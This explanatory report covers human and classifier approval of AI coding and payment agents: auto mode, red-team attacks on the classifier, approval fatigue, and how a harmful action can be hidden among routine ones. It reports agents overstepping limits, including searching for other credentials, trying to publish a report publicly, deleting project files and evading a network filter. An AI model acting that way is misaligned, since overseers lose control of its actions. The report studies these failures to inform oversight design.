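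Larger comparisons also find that different models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice answers from 71 models. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions. In 87 per cent of cases in Kaddour and colleagues' study, the three models made the same prediction about whether an attempt would succeed, but only 13 per cent of those shared predictions were correct.

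*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that such figures depend on what one compares them with. Any two competent judges will both get easy questions right and hard ones wrong, so their answers would correlate somewhat even if neither had influenced the other. Begin and colleagues' questions also concerned common misconceptions, which may have raised their figure. These are good reasons not to conclude that AI models are more alike than people would be. But a second opinion from a checker that fails on the hard cases is still no use on them, whatever the cause.

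A payment limit also protects the firm less when all copies of the agent make the same mistake. Suppose 200 copies each receive a $250 invoice from the same supplier, with a notice that its bank account has changed. If 200 branch managers received the notice, one of them would probably ring the supplier and warn the others. The copies are likely to all treat it the same way, and every payment is below the $300 limit. If one such notice in a hundred is a fraud that the agents would miss, the expected loss is 1 per cent of $50,000, or $500. The firm should apply the limit to the total that all the copies are about to pay into the new account. One question to the manager, which costs $3, then covers all 200 payments.

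## How human approval of AI agents works in practice

An agent that asks at the right moments protects the firm only if the manager reads its questions before answering them. Most of the evidence on whether people do this comes from coding agents, which write and run software on a programmer's computer. Anthropic has published figures on how approval works in its agent Claude Code, and OpenAI has done the same for Codex.

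### The controls that products offer

The simplest control is an approval prompt, in which the agent shows the user a command and waits for a yes or no before running it. Users who tire of approving the same command can add it to a list of commands the agent may run without asking. A firm can cap spending, for example with a card that declines any payment above $300. A sandbox is a closed environment that limits what the agent can affect, for example by letting it change files in only one folder.

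OpenAI's Codex has a sandbox, which limits what the agent can technically do, and a separate approval policy, which determines when it has to ask. Under the policies that OpenAI lists, Codex can ask before running any command outside a trusted set, ask only when it needs to leave the sandbox, or never ask. *Running Codex safely* describes the network rule that OpenAI uses for its own staff, under which Codex may contact expected websites, can't contact forbidden ones, and needs approval for unfamiliar ones.

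Products set these controls very differently. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, compared six coding agents. ("YOLO mode" is slang for letting an agent run without approvals.)

| Product | Changing files in the project | Files outside the project | Sandbox for commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Asks | Asks | Optional |
| Codex | Allowed | Asks to read, can't write | On, but the user can rerun a failed command outside it |
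| OpenCode | Allowed | Asks | None |
| Gemini CLI | Asks | Not allowed | Optional |
| Cursor | Allowed | Allowed | On, but the user can rerun a failed command outside it |
| VS Code Copilot | Asks | Not allowed | Optional |

The two middle columns cover only each product's own file tools. An agent can often change a file by running a command instead, so most of the products also check commands against lists of patterns.

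### Approval by a second model

Anthropic and OpenAI now also let a second model answer approval prompts. Anthropic introduced this as an option in March (*Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026). On 14 August it became the default for new sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026), and in October the company said it would extend the option to most of its other Claude apps.

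Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how the system decides which of the agent's actions to allow. The agent can read files and edit them inside the project without a check. Nearly everything else goes to a classifier, a model that allows or blocks each action. It makes a quick first pass that errs towards blocking, then a slower second pass over whatever the first one flagged. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to approve an action. After a block, the agent looks for a safer method. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the system refers the matter to the user.

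Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 ordinary actions by its staff's agents and on 52 real cases in which an agent went too far.

| Check | Harmless actions blocked | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| First pass only | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both passes | 0.4% | 17% |

Like a higher delegation limit, the second pass reduces interruptions but makes the system less safe. If one action in 10,000 is dangerous, then over 10,000 actions the second pass avoids about 810 needless blocks and lets through, on average, an extra 0.1 dangerous actions. This is worthwhile if a dangerous action does less than about 7,800 times as much harm as a needless block. The 17 per cent figure comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 per cent.

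In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A user who asks an agent to tidy up a proposed code change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

In OpenAI's version, a separate agent decides whether Codex may act outside its sandbox. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes this as a change of reviewer that gives Codex no new permissions, because the sandbox stays the same. In OpenAI's own use, Codex stopped for a person about 200 times less often than with manual approval, and the reviewing agent approved around 99 per cent of requests. OpenAI reports that Codex found an acceptable alternative after more than half of the refusals.

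Deliberate attacks are a harder test. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, wrote attacks meant to get past Anthropic's classifier, which missed 12 per cent of them before Anthropic strengthened it and 7 per cent afterwards. Another firm, Trajectory Labs, planted hostile instructions in material that the agents read. It tried 72 scenarios ten times each, and none succeeded against three Claude models running in auto mode. But only 0.09 per cent of attempts succeeded against recent Claude models with no check on their actions, so this result is stronger evidence of the models' own resistance than of the classifier's effectiveness.

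### How carefully people review

Claude Code's users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts, according to Anthropic, which had earlier put the figure at 93 per cent. A careful reviewer would also approve 97 per cent if that share of the requests were harmless, so the figure doesn't prove that users are careless. They reject 39 per cent of the plans that the agent submits before starting work, so they probably read plans more closely. They also have more reasons to reject a plan, because a safe plan may still not be what they wanted.

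Many users avoid approval prompts. In June 2026, about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule letting some commands run without approval, and many of those rules were broad enough to let almost anything run. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes earlier Anthropic research, in which new users approved everything automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions. That share rose above 40 per cent with experience, according to a summary reposted by CFA UK, but experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. Some of them had apparently switched from approving each step to watching for trouble.

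To measure how much reviewers miss, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work with a coding agent in a test environment. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. They refused it in 143 cases (13.6 per cent). The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89 per cent).

The testers would have added little as a second check. They caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, so having a person review every command as well would have raised the share caught from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent.

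This is the best available measurement of approval in practice, but it comes from the company that sells the classifier. The testers were also working on someone else's project and had nothing of their own to lose, so a programmer guarding her own files would probably be more careful. We can't assume from this result that an office manager catches 13.6 per cent of bad invoices. But the difference between the testers and the classifier is so large that more careful testers would probably have narrowed it without reversing it.

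Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't asked for occurred in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker because it doesn't include how often each kind of session was flagged. If the systems flagged 1 per cent of manual sessions and 3 per cent of automatic ones, serious harm would be slightly more common in auto mode, at 0.072 per cent of all sessions against 0.063 per cent. Users also choose the mode, and they may choose manual approval for riskier work.

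### Fatigue, measured and simulated

Anthropic's testers caught about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people, and those who got through more prompts may have been hastier from the start. Still, the difference is consistent with approval fatigue, the decline in scrutiny as requests accumulate, among people who oversee agents.

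*Oversight Has a Capacity* examines how many actions an agent should refer to a reviewer who gets tired. Its author, Emre Turan, labelled 125 actions by hand as safe, needing approval or unacceptable, and deliberately included many hard cases. Fixed rules scored the clear cases for risk, and a language model scored the rest. The scores are real measurements, and an agent relying on them would have had to refer nearly all the safe actions to avoid missing any dangerous one.

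Turan also measured how far three reviewers agreed about which actions were risky. The reviewers were language models told to act as a cautious, a pragmatic and a strict reviewer. Their kappa, a statistic that measures agreement, was 0.52, which is usually described as moderate. Kappa is 0 when reviewers agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. If two reviewers each call half of all actions risky, they will agree on 50 per cent by chance, and a kappa of 0.52 means that they agree on 76 per cent. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe and the cautious one 45, so much of the disagreement came from the roles Turan gave them. The result shows that the right answer depends on how much risk a firm will accept, but it is weak evidence of how often real colleagues would disagree.

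The finding that more referrals can make an agent less safe comes from a simulation. Turan assumed that a reviewer catches every dangerous action up to some number of reviews, and that the chance of catching one then falls by two percentage points with each further review until it reaches 20 per cent.

| Reviews before attention falls | Safest share of actions to refer | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if all are referred |
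|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

An attacker could exploit such a reviewer by hiding one harmful action among many routine ones. Suppose the reviewer's attention starts to fall after 25 reviews and the agent refers 88 per cent of routine actions. A harmful action that follows 50 routine ones is then the 45th review, 20 past that point, and has a 40 per cent chance of getting through. If the agent refers only 26 per cent of routine actions, the attacker needs about 100 of them before the harmful one has any chance of getting through.

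Turan acknowledges that these results follow from the decline in attention he assumes. Even when exhausted, his assumed reviewer catches 20 per cent of dangerous actions, which is more than the testers in Anthropic's test caught when they were fresh. Sending people fewer prompts may therefore not be enough to make them careful.

The problem could get worse as firms run more agents at once. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report prepared for the Australian government, lists as one of its concerns that oversight could become overloaded before people can intervene.

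### When approval has failed

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents misusing files. Some describe real losses, such as deleted home directories, while others describe attacks that researchers demonstrated or weaknesses that nobody had yet exploited. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the reports. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the approval prompt didn't give the user enough information to judge the action. Some reports had both problems.

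In one approval prompt, an agent asked to run a set-up script. The command was short and looked routine, but approving it allowed everything in the script. The prompt didn't show what the script did, so a reviewer would have had to open it to find out.

The 290 reports don't show how often approval fails, because people rarely file one when they refuse a dangerous command and nothing happens, and nobody knows how many sessions the reports came from. The products' own safeguards contributed to 218 reports, more than user review did, and mistakes by the model contributed to 168.

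### What overseeing does to the overseer

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that approving an agent's work gradually makes people worse at judging it. They build on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation about industrial automation. When a machine does nearly all the work, its operators lose practice and stop following what it is doing, so they are least prepared when they need to take over. A programmer who only approves code will similarly get worse at spotting bad code.

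Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often train models on signs of user approval. Tired users approve whatever is fluent and easy to skim, so training rewards confident summaries, which make later reviews even more superficial.

This is a position paper, and much of its evidence on lost skills comes from other uses of AI, such as writing essays. Nobody has yet shown the whole loop occurring with an agent. One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise as it works. This difference is real, but it doesn't establish how quickly people could learn.

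Their practical suggestions don't depend on the whole argument. A firm can have reviewers write down their own decision before seeing the agent's, show them related actions together, or move them between tasks. It can also plant known errors among the requests. If a reviewer catches 3 of 20, the firm knows its approvals provide little protection. But planted errors are a form of surveillance, and if a firm used them to rank its staff, reviewers would soon start looking for them.

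### When a prompt is still worth its cost

Asking even a careless reviewer can be worthwhile, because a careless answer takes little time. Suppose one action in a hundred is a mistake and a prompt takes five seconds of a manager's time, which costs about 8 cents at $60 an hour. The prompt is worthwhile if 1 per cent of the possible loss, multiplied by the share of mistakes the manager catches, is more than 8 cents. The table uses the rates from Anthropic's test.

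| Situation | Share of mistakes the prompt stops | Smallest loss that justifies the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| No classifier, early in a session | 17% | $49 |
| No classifier, after 50 prompts | 5% | $167 |
| Prompt as well as a classifier | 0.6% | about $1,500 |

If the interruption really costs her a minute, because she loses her place in other work, these losses are twelve times as large.

A firm without a classifier should therefore keep its approval prompts for any action that could do moderate harm, even if its staff are tired of them. Once a classifier checks every action, a prompt is worth adding only where a mistake would do serious harm. Anthropic similarly recommends that users still review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

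Users also know what they meant, while a classifier can only infer it. A user who asked for a tidy-up can say at once whether that included overwriting the project's history. Most of the classifier's misses that Anthropic examined were mistakes about consent. A prompt asking whether the user's request covered the action might therefore do more good than one displaying the command, though no one seems to have tested this.

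Firms can also delay approval until the agent has finished its work. Understanding AI's *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard* argues that people should let an agent work freely in a sandbox and then review the finished proposal before anyone uses it, as companies already do with blueprints and new code. A person then makes one decision about the whole result instead of many decisions about parts of it. This doesn't work for an action that takes effect at once, such as a payment.

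Many developers and researchers now favour graduated autonomy, in which the firm requires approval for fewer actions as the agent proves reliable, but still requires it for risky or irreversible ones. This is like raising a branch's limit after a clean record, and it needs the same caution, because a good record of editing files is little evidence that the agent will handle payments reliably.

### Limits that the agent can't ignore

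An agent told not to spend more than $300 could still do so, but a card that declines larger payments enforces the limit whether or not the agent follows instructions. Banks enforce lending limits in the same way, with payment systems that block the release of a large loan if only a branch manager has signed for it.

Instructions are often not enough. In 56 of the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues studied, the agent had not followed an explicit instruction, either because it ignored the instruction or because it lost it from working memory during a long session. Rules can also fail when a product enforces them on only some of its tools. In 77 reports, the agent ran a command that did something the product's file rules were meant to control.

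Agents also exceed their authority while trying to finish the job. Anthropic describes one that couldn't log in to a service partway through a task and began searching its environment for other credentials, which might have been meant for a different task. Another agent, according to Anthropic, couldn't upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public website, but the classifier stopped it. Both agents treated a barrier as a problem to solve, when a person would probably have asked, and neither was pursuing an aim of its own.

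As models have become more capable, failure to stay within authorised scope has become a reason to delay releases. Reuters reported in September 2026, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its scope in internal tests. Limits that depend on the agent's compliance offer little protection with such a model.

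External limits can also fail. The Press Trust of India reported in September that an agent in one of OpenAI's training runs got past a filter on its network access and contacted an outside chatbot. The incident is evidence against Understanding AI's view that sandboxes make agents easy to control, at least for the most capable models. For a firm whose agent pays invoices, the card and the sandbox still prevent most of the damage an ordinary mistake could do. The firm should also set a daily spending limit on the card to catch a run of small payments.

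Users may turn off an external limit that is too strict. Sandboxes that blocked legitimate work or left valuable files exposed contributed to 41 of the 290 reports. Repeated offers to rerun failed commands outside the sandbox led some users to turn the sandbox off. One user disabled a protection against deleting files so that an agent could remove duplicates, and the agent later deleted 90 per cent of the project.

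Zhong and colleagues propose making mistakes reversible instead. They built a file system that holds back an agent's changes until the user accepts them. In 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects, agents noticed and undid the damage in 8, and the user could still reject it in the other 3. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before and interrupted the user less. The designers ran these tests themselves, but the approach fits the principle that an agent needs less confidence to act without asking when the possible loss is smaller. The system can't undo a leak, so it still asks before an agent reads sensitive files.

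### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that assess individuals' creditworthiness. An agent that orders a firm's office supplies would normally fall outside this category.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, watch for anomalies and interpret its output. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output, stop the system, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestions too readily. The article does not require a person to approve every decision, so a bank could let a system decide small consumer loans alone as long as its staff could supervise and overrule it effectively.

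These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that amendments to the Act had postponed the high-risk rules until 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

Singapore's guidance for AI agents is voluntary but more specific about when an agent should ask for approval. The Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency, wants organisations to define checkpoints that need human approval. It suggests placing them at high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and limits that users set for themselves.

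Mitchell and colleagues object that rules on oversight barely address whether people can do what the rules expect at each decision. A log can show that a member of staff approved 97 per cent of an agent's requests without showing whether she understood them or would have noticed a bad one. A bank preparing for December 2027 could find out by planting errors among the requests.
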